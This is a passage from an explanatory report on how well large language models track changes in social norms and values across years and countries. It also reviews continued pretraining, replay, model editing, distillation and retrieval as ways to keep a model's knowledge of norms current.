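Gemini's average score was 0.40 with the steps in the right order and 0.28 with them shuffled, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Claude's scores were 0.35 and 0.27, a difference only slightly larger than chance could plausibly explain. GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference, and Qwen, which had captured the most movement, showed none. Most countries had only two steps, so shuffling could only swap them. In the 14 countries with three steps, the differences were larger, and GPT-5.5's also became clear. When Daryani and colleagues instead left out nine countries with missing questions, only Gemini still showed a clear difference.

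Countries whose values change direction are a harder test. In Indonesia, India, Jordan, Japan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, values moved one way and then turned back sharply. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's estimates changed direction by at least 120 degrees at the same survey and moved at least half the real distance around the turn. They tested four models on all six countries, and the models reproduced the reversal in four of the 24 cases. Claude and GPT-5.5 reproduced Japan's reversal, GPT-5.5 reproduced Indonesia's and Gemini reproduced Jordan's.

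In three more cases, a model's path turned sharply but covered little distance. For Zimbabwe, Claude's path turned by 150 degrees, close to the real 146, but covered only 19% of the distance. Even the seven sharp turns are weak evidence of knowledge. If a model's steps pointed in random directions, a third of its turns, or eight out of 24, would be 120 degrees or more.

### Twenty years of manners

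Models can learn from a lot of commentary on people's answers about God or homosexuality, but people write much less about whether it is acceptable to eat on a bus. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested four models on the 150 everyday norms that people in 90 societies had rated in 2023 and 2024.

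Within a society, the models' ratings of the 150 norms closely matched people's ratings, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. The models were much worse at telling societies apart. On average, they estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size, and for a typical norm, their ranking of societies correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting and worst on behaviours such as talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss cultural differences over vulgar behaviour more openly, so more of this knowledge gets into training text.

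In an additional test, reported in the study's supplement, Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings now and "twenty years ago, say, in year 2003". They compared the estimated change with the actual change for 26 societies and 120 norms, using a comparable survey from 2000 to 2003. Ten of the norms were about listening to music on headphones, which had become much more acceptable as portable devices spread. The table gives the results with and without these ten norms.

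| | Correlation with real change | Without headphones | Right direction | Without headphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.35 | 65% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 0.24 | −0.08 | 52% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 46% | 45% |
| Guessing "more acceptable" every time | – | – | 56% | 51% |

With the headphones excluded, estimates from three of the four models showed no sign of knowledge about which norms had changed. GPT-5 and Claude had seemed to show some when the headphones were included, but a general awareness that everyone now owns a phone and earphones could account for it. Only Gemini did better than guessing that every norm had loosened, and it captured very little of the size of the changes. Its estimate changed by only 0.08 points for each point of real change in a norm.

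The two surveys questioned different people and differed somewhat in design, so some of the measured change is noise that no model could predict. That noise would lower every model's score, but it can't explain why Gemini did so much better than the rest. Estimates of change from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini also correlated with one another at only 0.19 to 0.49, although the three had largely agreed on which norms they could place across societies.

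### Old surveys and few dates

Each of the three tests can check a model's knowledge only up to the year of its last survey. ChronoCulture ends in 2022, Daryani and colleagues' data in 2023 and the survey of manners in 2024. A model that had learned about changes in 2025 would get no credit for it, and might even look out of date. For example, American support for same-sex marriage peaked in 2022 and has since fallen. A model whose answers reflected that fall could match a survey from the years when support was still rising better than the one from 2022.

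The tests cover few dates, which limits what they can show about how a change unfolded. ChronoCulture scores each question at two dates, so it can't distinguish a steady trend from a sudden jump, and it counts a rise followed by an equal fall as stable. Even with three or four surveys per country, Daryani and colleagues classified the paths of 20 of their 40 countries as ambiguous, mostly because sampling error left their shape uncertain. Their map also combines several questions on each axis, so opposite changes in a country's answers to two questions can cancel out and leave its position unchanged, whereas ChronoCulture would register both changes.

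Saha and colleagues used different models and scoring methods from Daryani and colleagues, but both teams found that models predict too little change and that naming a year barely helps. This agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, though their data overlap because both rely on the World Values Survey. Neither team tested the most capable models available at the end of 2026.

### Missing knowledge or poor prompts

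A model may know how a society has changed and still fail to use that knowledge when a prompt names a year. Daryani and colleagues say their results don't rule this out. Eriksson and colleagues likewise can't tell whether their models lacked information about particular societies or the prompts failed to draw it out.

Some results suggest that the models have more knowledge than their usual answers show. Naming the early year improved ChronoCulture answers about the largest changes, and the models often predicted the right direction of change even when they greatly underestimated its size. When Eriksson and colleagues questioned the models about 16 societies in the local language rather than English, the estimated differences between societies grew enough to make up 22–69% of the shortfall.

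More variation doesn't always mean more knowledge, though. In a follow-up with four countries and their four languages, the extra differences matched the survey better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the real differences between them in either English or Arabic. The three teams compared places, and none tested whether local-language prompts help with differences between dates.

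On other questions, models seem to lack knowledge of the change itself. After large changes in views on democracy and social inequality, the models' answers in ChronoCulture moved in the right direction only about half the time. If the models had merely underestimated these changes, they should have gotten the direction right much more often.

The tests may also have given the models too little opportunity to reason. Saha and colleagues limited each reply to 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) and told the models to return only the percentages. A person asked about army rule in Bangladesh in 1996 might first try to remember who was in power and what had happened in the years before, and some models can work through a question in a similar way before they answer. But this is evidently not enough by itself. In the test of manners, both GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before answering every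 question, yet only Gemini showed any knowledge of change beyond the headphones.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the same models about the same pairs with and without room to reason, in English and in the local language, and then with relevant historical material in the prompt. If better prompts alone closed most of the gap, developers could improve the answers without changing the model. If only the added material helped, someone would have to supply the missing knowledge through further training or with each question.

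## Training a model further on newer text

When a model's knowledge of a society is out of date, developers can resume its training on newer text. Researchers call this continued pretraining, because the model is still trained to predict the next word. Training a new model from scratch would cost far more. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) puts the price at tens of millions of dollars for a model on the scale of GPT-4.5. But much of the text that developers collect in any year was written earlier, and an update can damage the model's old knowledge without properly teaching it what has changed.

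### Old pages in new collections

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, an archive that has copied web pages since 2007 and releases a new collection, or dump, roughly every month. Each dump contains pages that were online when Common Crawl copied them, regardless of when people wrote them. An etiquette guide from 2012 that is still online can therefore appear in a 2026 dump, often without a date.

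In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured the effect using Wikipedia, which keeps every dated version of its articles. For about 5,000 of the most edited articles, they collected the text from every month between April 2016 and April 2023, then tested how well open models predicted each version. They define a model's effective cutoff as the month whose versions it predicts best. RedPajama's training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in the training data were versions from before 2023.

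Software for removing duplicates misses many old copies, because a few extra spaces or different citation numbers can get a copy past the filter. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excludes Wikipedia's own website, but other sites had copied so many Wikipedia articles that models trained on the dataset still had an effective cutoff of around January 2020.

Repeating recent text in the training data can also help keep a model current. A dataset called the Pile contains three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained on it had an effective cutoff of that month. Without the repeats, the cutoff was earlier. A developer could repeat recent writing about norms in the same way, but would first have to know when people wrote it. Unlike a Wikipedia article, an undated advice page has no edit history to check.

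Older dumps also outnumber recent ones. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) assembled 114 dumps for *TiC-LM*, dating from May 2013 to July 2024. A model trained equally on all 114 would get only about a tenth of its text from the latest twelve, which also contain old pages.

Readers can learn little about this mixture from a developer's published cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September, a gap of two to three months. The previous version came out on 9 June with a cutoff of January, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Google DeepMind's September model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), lists a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025. Cheaper models can have older cutoffs. Haiku 4.5, the cheapest model in Anthropic's comparison table in September 2026,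 had a cutoff of February 2025. These gaps are all short compared with the lag of 4.5 to 7 years that Daryani and colleagues measured in answers about values, so releasing models faster would remove only a little of that lag.

### Continued pretraining, step by step

Li and colleagues used their 114 dumps to test continued pretraining over eleven years of English web text. They gave models one dump at a time, as if each month were the present. Every model was first trained on 110 billion tokens from May 2013 and then updated 113 times. The largest models had three billion weights, which is small by current standards.

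The first step in an update is choosing the text. The researchers filtered out low-quality pages and removed near-duplicates within each month, but they kept pages that resembled those from earlier months because removing them might have discarded updated pages in which only a few facts had changed. The same precaution matters for norms. A company's 2026 staff handbook may match its 2019 handbook word for word except in the paragraph on remote work, and a filter that compares the two could discard the newer version.

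Next, the developer sets the learning rate, which controls how much each piece of text changes the weights. It usually rises to a peak at the start of an update and then falls gradually, so that the last adjustments are small. The best peak for these monthly updates was 0.0001, a thirtieth of the peak in the first round of training. Higher peaks made every result worse. Lower peaks protected old knowledge, but the models learned less from the new text. In a variant of this schedule, the peak falls from one update to the next.

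The third choice is how much old text to mix in, which is called replay. If an update in month t uses B tokens, a share α comes from the new month and the earlier months divide the rest equally:

- from the new month: αB
- from each earlier month: (1 − α)B / (t − 1)

The researchers compared α = 1/t, which gives every month an equal share of the tokens, with α = 1/2, which gives the newest month half. In their largest runs, each update used about 2.9 billion tokens. By the 114th month, α = 1/t left only about 26 million of these for the newest text, less than 1%, while α = 1/2 left nearly 1.5 billion.

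Finally, the developer has to check both old and new knowledge. Li and colleagues kept some pages from every month out of training and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. The table gives the results for the three-billion-weight models. A score of 0 means the perplexity equals that of a model trained from scratch on text from the whole period, and lower scores are better. A score of 0.082 means the perplexity is about 8.5% higher than that model's.

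| Method | Earlier months | Latest month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Replay, all months equal | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Replay, half new text | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, half new text, falling peak | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Models trained only on new text predicted the latest month best but forgot the most. Replay, which mixes older text into the training data, almost eliminated the forgetting. When half the text was new and the peak learning rate fell with each update, the updated models matched or beat periodic retraining on every reported measure, with 2.6 times less computation. The comparison slightly favors the updated models, because a model retrained every two years is often more than a year old. Retraining every month would give better scores but require an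 enormous amount of computation.

Developers also have to check that an update hasn't changed how a model behaves. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model it builds on, on an automatic safety test in several languages. Reviewers found that nearly all the losses were false alarms or not serious, but a test of knowledge alone would not have revealed them.

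### Replay suits some subjects better than others

Replay helps on web text as a whole, but its effect varies by subject. Li and colleagues tested their models on accepted answers from a mathematics question-and-answer site and from Stack Overflow, a similar site for programming. They also tested them on the manuals of two programming libraries, NumPy, whose origins go back to 1995, and PyTorch, released in 2016. The scores below are for the latest month, and lower is again better.

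| Subject | New text only | Half new text | All months equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

Replaying old answers to mathematical questions helps because they are still correct, but replay harmed the models' knowledge of PyTorch, since many of the repeated pages predated its release. Norms are likely to vary as much as these subjects do. Replay will probably help a model learn table manners, which have hardly changed since 2001, and hinder it in learning the norms of office work, which changed in 2020, yet one update has to cover both. Li and colleagues suggest that future methods could adapt the share of old text, but someone would still have to know which norms are changing.

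Replay without dates also creates a problem with norms, which the perplexity scores don't reveal. If 40% of older pages on remote work approve of it and 70% of new ones do, a model trained on half of each, without dates, gets its best score by predicting approval 55% of the time, which is wrong for both periods. If all 114 months count equally, it should predict 40.3%, as though the norm had hardly changed.

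The tests on Wikipedia suggest that a model trained further on newer text is more likely to forget norms that people have abandoned than norms that last. Models trained without replay kept most of their factual knowledge, and their performance on a given month of Wikipedia often peaked years after they had trained on that month's dump, evidently because later dumps repeated many of the same facts. New writing reinforces lasting norms in the same way, but it reinforces abandoned ones less and less.

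### Why the old answer can survive an update

Models can also fail to forget outdated answers. Bell and colleagues call the loss of accuracy that comes when the world changes "time-shift forgetting", though the model has usually kept its old answer. *Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) introduced EvolvingQA to test whether updates replace such answers.

The researchers started with a model trained on the February 2023 version of Wikipedia. Then they trained it on the passages that editors changed in each of the next six months. GPT-3.5 wrote questions about unchanged, new and changed facts. One changed fact was Azerbaijan's place on the Human Development Index, which went from 88th to 91st. For questions about changed facts, the researchers scored each model against both the old answer and the new one.

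The table shows the scores after the sixth update, from 0 to 100, with credit for each correct word. K-Adapter and LoRA freeze many of a model's weights and train small additional parts.

| Training method | Unchanged facts | Outdated answers | Updated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| All weights | 7.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| K-Adapter | 9.4 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| LoRA | 9.3 | 7.9 | 8.4 |

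Training all the weights lowered the model's score on unchanged facts by a quarter, yet the model still matched the outdated answers nearly as well as the updated ones. When Kim and colleagues gave the models both answers to choose from, the models picked the outdated one more than half the time.

They attribute this to small gradients. A gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment a text makes to the model's weights, and the gradients from edited passages were too small to replace the old answer. Changes to numbers and dates were especially hard to learn. One possible reason is that an edited passage mostly repeats names and dates the model already predicts well, so the one changed detail has little influence.

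The evidence is limited, because the model had only 737 million weights and, even before the updates, answered only about 5% of the questions on unchanged facts exactly right. TiC-LM later reported a more encouraging result with larger models. Models trained on half new text with a falling peak learning rate scored 0.027 for the latest month on names in changed Wikipedia passages, compared with 0.035 for periodic retraining (lower is better). That test measures the probability a model gives to the new name, so a model could improve on it while still giving the old name a higher probability.

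Training gets an even weaker signal from a changed norm than from a changed fact. When a model has to choose between two words, the average push on its preference is proportional to q − p, where q is the share of the new text that uses a word and p is the probability the model currently gives that word. If the model gives a new president's name a probability of 0.05 and all the new text uses that name, the push is 0.95. If approval of a practice rises from 60% of pages to 65%, and the model still gives approval a probability of 0.60, the push is 0.05, nineteen times weaker. That 0.05 is the average of larger pushes that nearly cancel out, +0.40 from each approving page and −0.60 from each disapproving page.

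Even if training gets this share exactly right, the model has learned the share of pages that express approval, not the share of people who approve. Most people who write about remote work have office jobs and strong opinions about those jobs. A survey would also reach people who have never written about remote work, such as many bus drivers.

### Changing only a few weights

If forgetting happens because new text disturbs weights that serve other purposes, one remedy is to change fewer weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) does this with memory layers, which are large tables of slots inside a model. Each token uses only a few of the slots. The method trains the slots that the new text uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It ranks the slots with TF-IDF, a formula search engines use to find the words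 that distinguish one document from others.

In one study, researchers taught models new facts by training all the weights, using LoRA, or using sparse memory fine-tuning. The models learned the new facts equally well, but their scores on an older set of questions fell by 89%, 71%, and 11% respectively. The models given sparse memory fine-tuning were built with memory layers, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes how to add these layers to an existing model. In its tests, the modified models learned quickly and forgot little, while training all the weights taught the models little and made them much worse at school mathematics problems.

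The same paper's second way of ranking slots preserved more old knowledge when the new material gave only a weak signal, as surveys do when their results move by a few points. But a method also has to learn the new material, and one that learned almost nothing could still score well on keeping old knowledge.

Both papers tested facts, and norms may also be harder to confine to a few slots. The name of a new minister appears in a narrow range of texts, but acceptance of remote work affects what a model should say about childcare, house prices, job interviews and what to wear on a workday. Much of that knowledge probably sits in slots that ordinary text uses all the time, which the method doesn't update.

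Model editing goes further and changes a single association. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first found the layers where a model retrieves a fact about a subject, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. In such a layer, the model multiplies a list of numbers k, which represents the subject, by a table of weights W. The result leads it to the answer "Paris". To make the answer "Rome", the editor works out the result v that would lead there and changes the weights. In its simplest form, the change is:

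W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new weights turn k into exactly v. They don't affect the result for a subject whose numbers are entirely unrelated to k, but they do change it for a similar subject. The full method adjusts the formula to limit such side effects.

Later studies found that an edited model often fails to apply the new fact to related questions. For example, it may place the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still give directions to it from the Louvre. The studies also found that models start to lose earlier edits and general abilities after many edits in a row.

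With norms, it is also hard to decide what to edit, because "Canadians' view of abortion" has no single answer to replace. An editor could choose v so that the model gives the current percentages, but would need a separate edit for each question and country, and an edit for Canada could also change the model's answers about the United States because the two subjects are similar. Worse, the edit overwrites the figures for 1999 unless the model already represents Canada in 1999 and Canada today as different subjects. In ChronoCulture, models seldom distinguished between two dates, which suggests that they often don't represent them separately.

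### Learning from a copy of the same model

Other methods use the model itself to limit the damage. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each possible next word. In self-distillation, the student and teacher are versions of the same model.

The older form, Learning without Forgetting, uses the model from before the update as the teacher. Training then minimises the following total:

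error on the new text + λ × (difference between the old and new models' outputs)

λ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the old outputs. In TiC-LM, this penalty gave the same three scores as training on new text alone (0.082, −0.011 and 0.145), so it prevented no measurable forgetting. Raising λ would not solve the problem for norms, because a stronger penalty preserves every old response distribution, including those that are now out of date.

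In a newer form of distillation, the teacher has a new document in its prompt, and the student learns to answer as the teacher does without the document. Because the student trains on its own answers, its weights tend to change less than if it trained on somebody else's text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, report that this method taught models new skills and facts better than ordinary fine-tuning and caused less forgetting.

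This form fits norms better than most, because the document can be a table of survey results. A teacher model given Canada's results from 1999 and 2022 could answer correctly about either year, and the student could learn both. The training questions would have to ask for percentages, because a teacher that answered as one Canadian at a time would pass on a distorted distribution. The method can't correct a teacher that misreads the table or softens a result it has learned to treat as offensive.

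*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), by Google researchers and a colleague at Cornell, combines distillation with practice on invented material. It describes a two-stage sleep cycle that starts with information a model has recently picked up and holds only in a fragile, short-term form. In the first stage, memory consolidation, a larger network learns to reproduce the smaller model's knowledge, which gives it room to store more without overwriting the rest. In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice data and learns from it by trial and error, without human supervision. Experiments on continual learning, absorbing new facts and learning from a few examples supported the value of the sleep cycle.

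Extra capacity could help a model retain an old norm alongside a new one, but a network that grows with every update becomes more expensive to run. Dreaming is riskier for norms than for mathematics, where a model can often check its own answer. A model that underestimates how much has changed in Bangladesh would write practice conversations that repeat the error, and no one could detect it from the conversations alone. The system's designers would need to check the invented data against surveys.

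### Training a model to tell years apart

Most of these methods struggle with norms because the model receives an old value and a new one without learning which year each belongs to. Li and colleagues suggest adding dates to training documents, which other researchers had already tried on a smaller scale.

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2022), Dhingra, Cole and colleagues put the year in front of each news article during training. This made the model better at recalling facts from the years it had seen. It also made the model easier to update, because the dates kept a new year's articles from contradicting the old ones. In the remote-work example, dates would let a model learn 40% for the earlier period and 70% for the later one instead of 55% for both. They would also make the model more likely to use the year given in a question. Current models mostly learn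 from undated pages, which may partly explain why naming a year helped so little in the tests of cultural change.

Developers can also adjust a finished model to a particular year. In *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions whose answers change over time, using the answers that were correct in a chosen year. Setting a model to 2022 improved its accuracy for that year by up to 62%, even when the questions named no date. They could also set a model back to an earlier year. This adjustment does not make a model better at comparing two years.

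In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith tried moving a model between years without further training. They fine-tuned copies of a model on text from different periods, then subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights to get what they call a time vector. Adding a blend of the vectors for two years to the original weights produced a model that did better on the years between them. This assumes that the years in between are a blend of the two. That is reasonable for a norm that drifts as generations replace one another. It would fail for American support for same-sex marriage, which was higher in 2022 than in either 2016 or 2026.

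Surveys offer the most direct training material, since they supply both the year and the response distribution. A developer can ask for the percentages in a named country and year and minimise the cross-entropy:

L = −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + … + qₖ log pₖ)

Here q₁ is the share of people who chose the first answer, p₁ is the model's prediction for it, and so on. The total is lowest when every prediction equals the real share, so if a share shifts from 60% to 65%, the model is trained directly to predict 65%. In web text, the same shift would appear only as a slight imbalance among thousands of pages.

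In *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), the sociologists Junsol Kim and Byungkyu Lee did something similar by training language models on individual answers to the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021, with the year of each interview as part of the input. The models were good at predicting answers for years in which a question had been left out, but less good for questions that had never been included. Filling such gaps is easier than updating a model, though, because there are usually surveys from before and after the gap. To find out whether this kind of training keeps a model current, researchers would have to withhold the newest survey wave from training and include countries where trends in values had reversed, so that a model couldn't succeed by extending a trend.

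Training on surveys also inherits their limits, since they leave out most everyday norms and take years to reach the public.

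## Keeping knowledge of norms outside the model's weights

Developers can also leave a model's weights unchanged and put current information in its prompt. The information can come from a search made when someone asks a question, from a written guide that people edit as norms change, or from an AI agent's notes on its past encounters. Correcting an outdated norm then means changing some text, which can take minutes.

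### Looking up a norm when someone asks

Retrieval means finding relevant text and adding it to the prompt before the model answers. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, tested retrieval on cultural questions, including one from the BLEnD benchmark about the most popular sports team in Ethiopia. The options were Coffee, LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. Without retrieval, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash chose Real Madrid. The right answer is Coffee, the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club.

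With web search on, software turned the question into a search query. A search engine found matching pages, and the software added the relevant passages to the prompt. Given this prompt, Gemini chose Coffee. Across all the questions about Ethiopia, search raised its accuracy from 60.3% to 74.2%.

The researchers also built their own knowledge base from four collections of cultural information. The software represented each entry as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and looked for entries similar to the question. The best version reached only 62.9% on Ethiopia, because the collections lacked many relevant facts. On NormAd's questions about acceptable behaviour, the entries often matched only the country or only the situation.

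Lee, Song and Kang (2026), in *CORAL*, tackle such mismatches by having a model check what the search finds. The model first chooses which language editions of Wikipedia to search, and the software retrieves five documents from each. The model then scores every document from 0 to 5 on relevance, usefulness, specificity and fit with the cultural context. A document needs at least 2 on each and a total of at least 6, where:

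total = relevance + (usefulness + specificity + fit) / 2

If the surviving documents don't answer the question, the model rewrites the query, reconsiders which editions to search and tries again.

Suppose someone asks whether office staff in South Korea may leave before their boss. An article about American offices might score 5, 3, 4 and 1. Its total is high, but the 1 for fit rules it out. An article about Korean offices in 2005 might score 5, 4, 4 and 4 and pass easily, because none of the four scores specifically measures a document's age.

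Two other studies show how much results depend on what the collection contains. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, tested a small model on Latin American music, food, film and similar subjects. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, asked for advice in situations where a norm applied but the question didn't mention it. The table's last two rows show how often the advice included at least one expected norm, and the other rows show the share of correct answers.

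| Study | Questions | No retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | BLEnD, Ethiopia only | 60.3% | 74.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | BLEnD, 13 language communities | 62.1% | 67.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | Korean culture | 48.1% | 58.9% |
| Poulenard and colleagues | Latin American culture | 60.2% | 93.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Advice, SafeWorld | 52.4% | 49.1–50.9% |
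| Zhang and colleagues | Advice, CultureBank | 81.3% | 45.3–50.1% |

The 93.4% is close to a best case because each question was based on one of the Wikipedia articles the system searched. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' collection drew on only 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, about five for each, so the three items added to a prompt probably often had little to do with the situation. In Lee and colleagues' study, a model with 235 billion weights chose documents for one with three billion, so some of the gain may come from what the larger model already knew.

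Software can retrieve survey results in the same way. *WorldValuesBench* (2024) describes the World Values Survey's data file, which has a row for each participant, a column for each question and fields for the date and place of the interview. To answer a question about Bangladeshi views on army rule, the software would have to find the right survey question, select the Bangladeshi participants in the latest wave, weight their answers and put the percentages in the prompt. If it used the 1996 survey instead of the 2018 one, the share who called army rule "very bad" would be 31 percentage points too high.

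### How retrieval goes wrong

Sometimes no recent source exists, especially for everyday manners. The search may then return an old, undated page, and a model can easily present it as current.

Web pages can also contain stereotypes. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues described people by a single trait, such as being a fighter, and asked models to pick each person's nationality from a list or answer that they were unsure. Gemini chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with web search than without it. The model also wrote stories about ten countries, and nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were. Neither web search nor the knowledge base made a detectable difference to these ratings. With search, Gemini sometimes summarised what it had found instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings.

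After a norm changes, most pages about it may still describe the old one. If a fifth of the relevant pages describe the new norm and the software picks five at random, there is a 33% chance that none of the five describes the new norm and a 6% chance that most do. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists contradictions between retrieved documents as one of three kinds of knowledge conflict. The other two are contradictions within the model's weights and contradictions between the weights and the prompt.

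In the last kind, a model may give the answer in its weights even when the prompt contradicts it. This seems uncommon when the prompt contains one clear source. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed such a source at least 94% of the time. Models are less likely to follow text that looks implausible, as when someone has crudely swapped one name for another. A true report of a dramatic change in a norm might also look implausible, though these tests concerned facts rather than norms.

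The opposite error may be a greater danger for norms. *Three Regimes* cites research in which, in over 60% of cases, even an irrelevant passage led six models to abandon the answer they had learned. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) notes that standard retrieval systems can follow a wrong document because they have no step to detect conflicts with the model's own knowledge. A model with fairly recent training could therefore give a worse answer after reading a page from 2009.

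### Written guides and norm bases

Web pages change without anyone checking them, so a developer may prefer a guide that named people maintain. An employer could write a page on what its staff consider acceptable, and software would add the relevant paragraph to each prompt. When a norm changed, an editor would rewrite its paragraph and keep the old version on file. Developers can also use prompt optimisation, in which a program revises the prompt's instructions and keeps the wording that scores best on a test.

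The Cultural Atlas, the source for NormAd's stories, is a large guide of this kind. Experts check its descriptions of each society, which *CultureForest* (2026) uses to test whether models can apply norms to particular situations. But experts can't cover every group and setting, so researchers have tried to collect norms automatically.

Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022), in *NORMSAGE*, extracted them from conversations. Their English material came mostly from television series such as *Friends*, and their Chinese material included text messages, phone calls and online videos. The software split each conversation into pieces of five lines and asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which norms were at work in each piece. It then ran three checks on every suggestion:

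- GPT-3 judged whether the norm was correct. The software dropped it if the probability of "yes", relative to "no", was below 0.7.
- GPT-3 judged whether the conversation supported the norm, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. The first two had to have a combined probability of at least 0.6. A contradiction counts because a scene in which someone breaks a norm can still reveal it.
- The software compared the norm's vector with those already collected and dropped near-duplicates, which it defined as a similarity above 0.95.

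This produced more than 20,000 norms. Crowd workers gave a sample from the best version an average of 4.6 out of 5 for correctness, but those norms had already passed GPT-3's check. The check didn't mention a year, so GPT-3 could reject a recent norm for contradicting older training text. The software could also discard a new norm as a duplicate of the old one if they differed only by the word "not", because such sentences can have very similar vectors.

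An entry's source also matters. One entry, which describes Pakistani couples who first meet on their wedding day, comes from the British sitcom *Citizen Khan*. Someone who doubts the entry can at least check the scene.

Later researchers have arranged cultural knowledge in graphs, which link items by named relationships. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one by questioning GPT-4o about daily life in five countries. Each link has the form "if someone does this, that follows", and the links form chains. In one Indonesian chain, a person looking for breakfast eats lontong (compressed rice), then chooses a side dish, then finds soto ayam (chicken soup). Unlike the separate statements NormSAGE produced, a graph like this can represent the order of events at a meal or a wedding.

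The graph contains 37,363 links in English and 16,709 in local languages. People from each country judged 81–97% of the English links they checked to be correct, but only 40–81% to be specific to that country. The Arabic links about Egypt scored lowest, with 13% judged specific to Egypt. All the links came from GPT-4o's weights, so the graph can't be more current than GPT-4o was. The graph also provides no outside source to check, a drawback that *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (2024) acknowledged in an earlier collection drawn from GPT-3.5.

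Poulenard and colleagues built their graphs from Wikipedia articles and recorded where each link came from. Their small model answered 93.4% of questions correctly when given passages from the articles and 89.7% when given the graph, because turning text into links loses some detail. But the graph needed less than a third as much text in the prompt, and they argue that graphs are easier to inspect and update.

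Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write norms for each new situation and pass them to a second model, which gives the advice. On SafeWorld, this raised the share of answers that included an expected norm from 52.4% to 76.8%. A person can read the norms before the second model uses them, but they come from the first model's weights and can be just as outdated. Zhang and colleagues note that a wrong norm can carry over into the advice, and that the system has no way to settle conflicts between norms.

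### What a date would add

None of these collections was designed to track change, but each entry could record when people followed the norm and when someone last checked the entry. As with dated training text, the old norm and the new one would then not contradict each other. An editor could also list every entry that nobody had checked for five years.

Search software could use the dates to rank what it finds. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (2026), an entry in a competition on everyday cultural knowledge, already does something similar with regions:

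score = (0.4 × keyword match + 0.6 × similarity in meaning) × (1 + region bonus)

A date bonus could work the same way. Suppose an entry from 2012 scores 0.80 and one from 2025 scores 0.70. A 20% bonus for recent entries would raise the newer entry's score to 0.84 and rank it first. For a question about 1999, the bonus should go to entries from around 1999 instead.

Each entry's date has to be the date of its evidence, because a page published in 2026 may copy its advice from a 1990 etiquette book. Even a correct date shows only how old the evidence is, so someone still has to check whether the norm has changed since.

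### Learning from encounters

People often learn a norm by breaking it and seeing how others react. An agent, a model that acts on someone's behalf over many steps, could learn the same way if it kept notes. The notes could record what people expect of one another, which surveys rarely cover.

In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) tested this using simulated versions of China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each scene, a small model, the learner, had to get something from a character played by a larger model. In one, the learner needed a freight contract from a logistics director in New Zealand, who would agree only if the learner was direct, appealed to common sense and didn't try to renegotiate settled points. The characters could turn cold or refuse, but their instructions forbade them from explaining the norms.

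After a conversation of at most four turns, the larger model gave the learner a reputation score for its behaviour. The score was 1 if the learner observed every norm on a list, 0 if it missed some and −1 if it broke any. The learner then repeated the 50 scenes for each culture in two more rounds.

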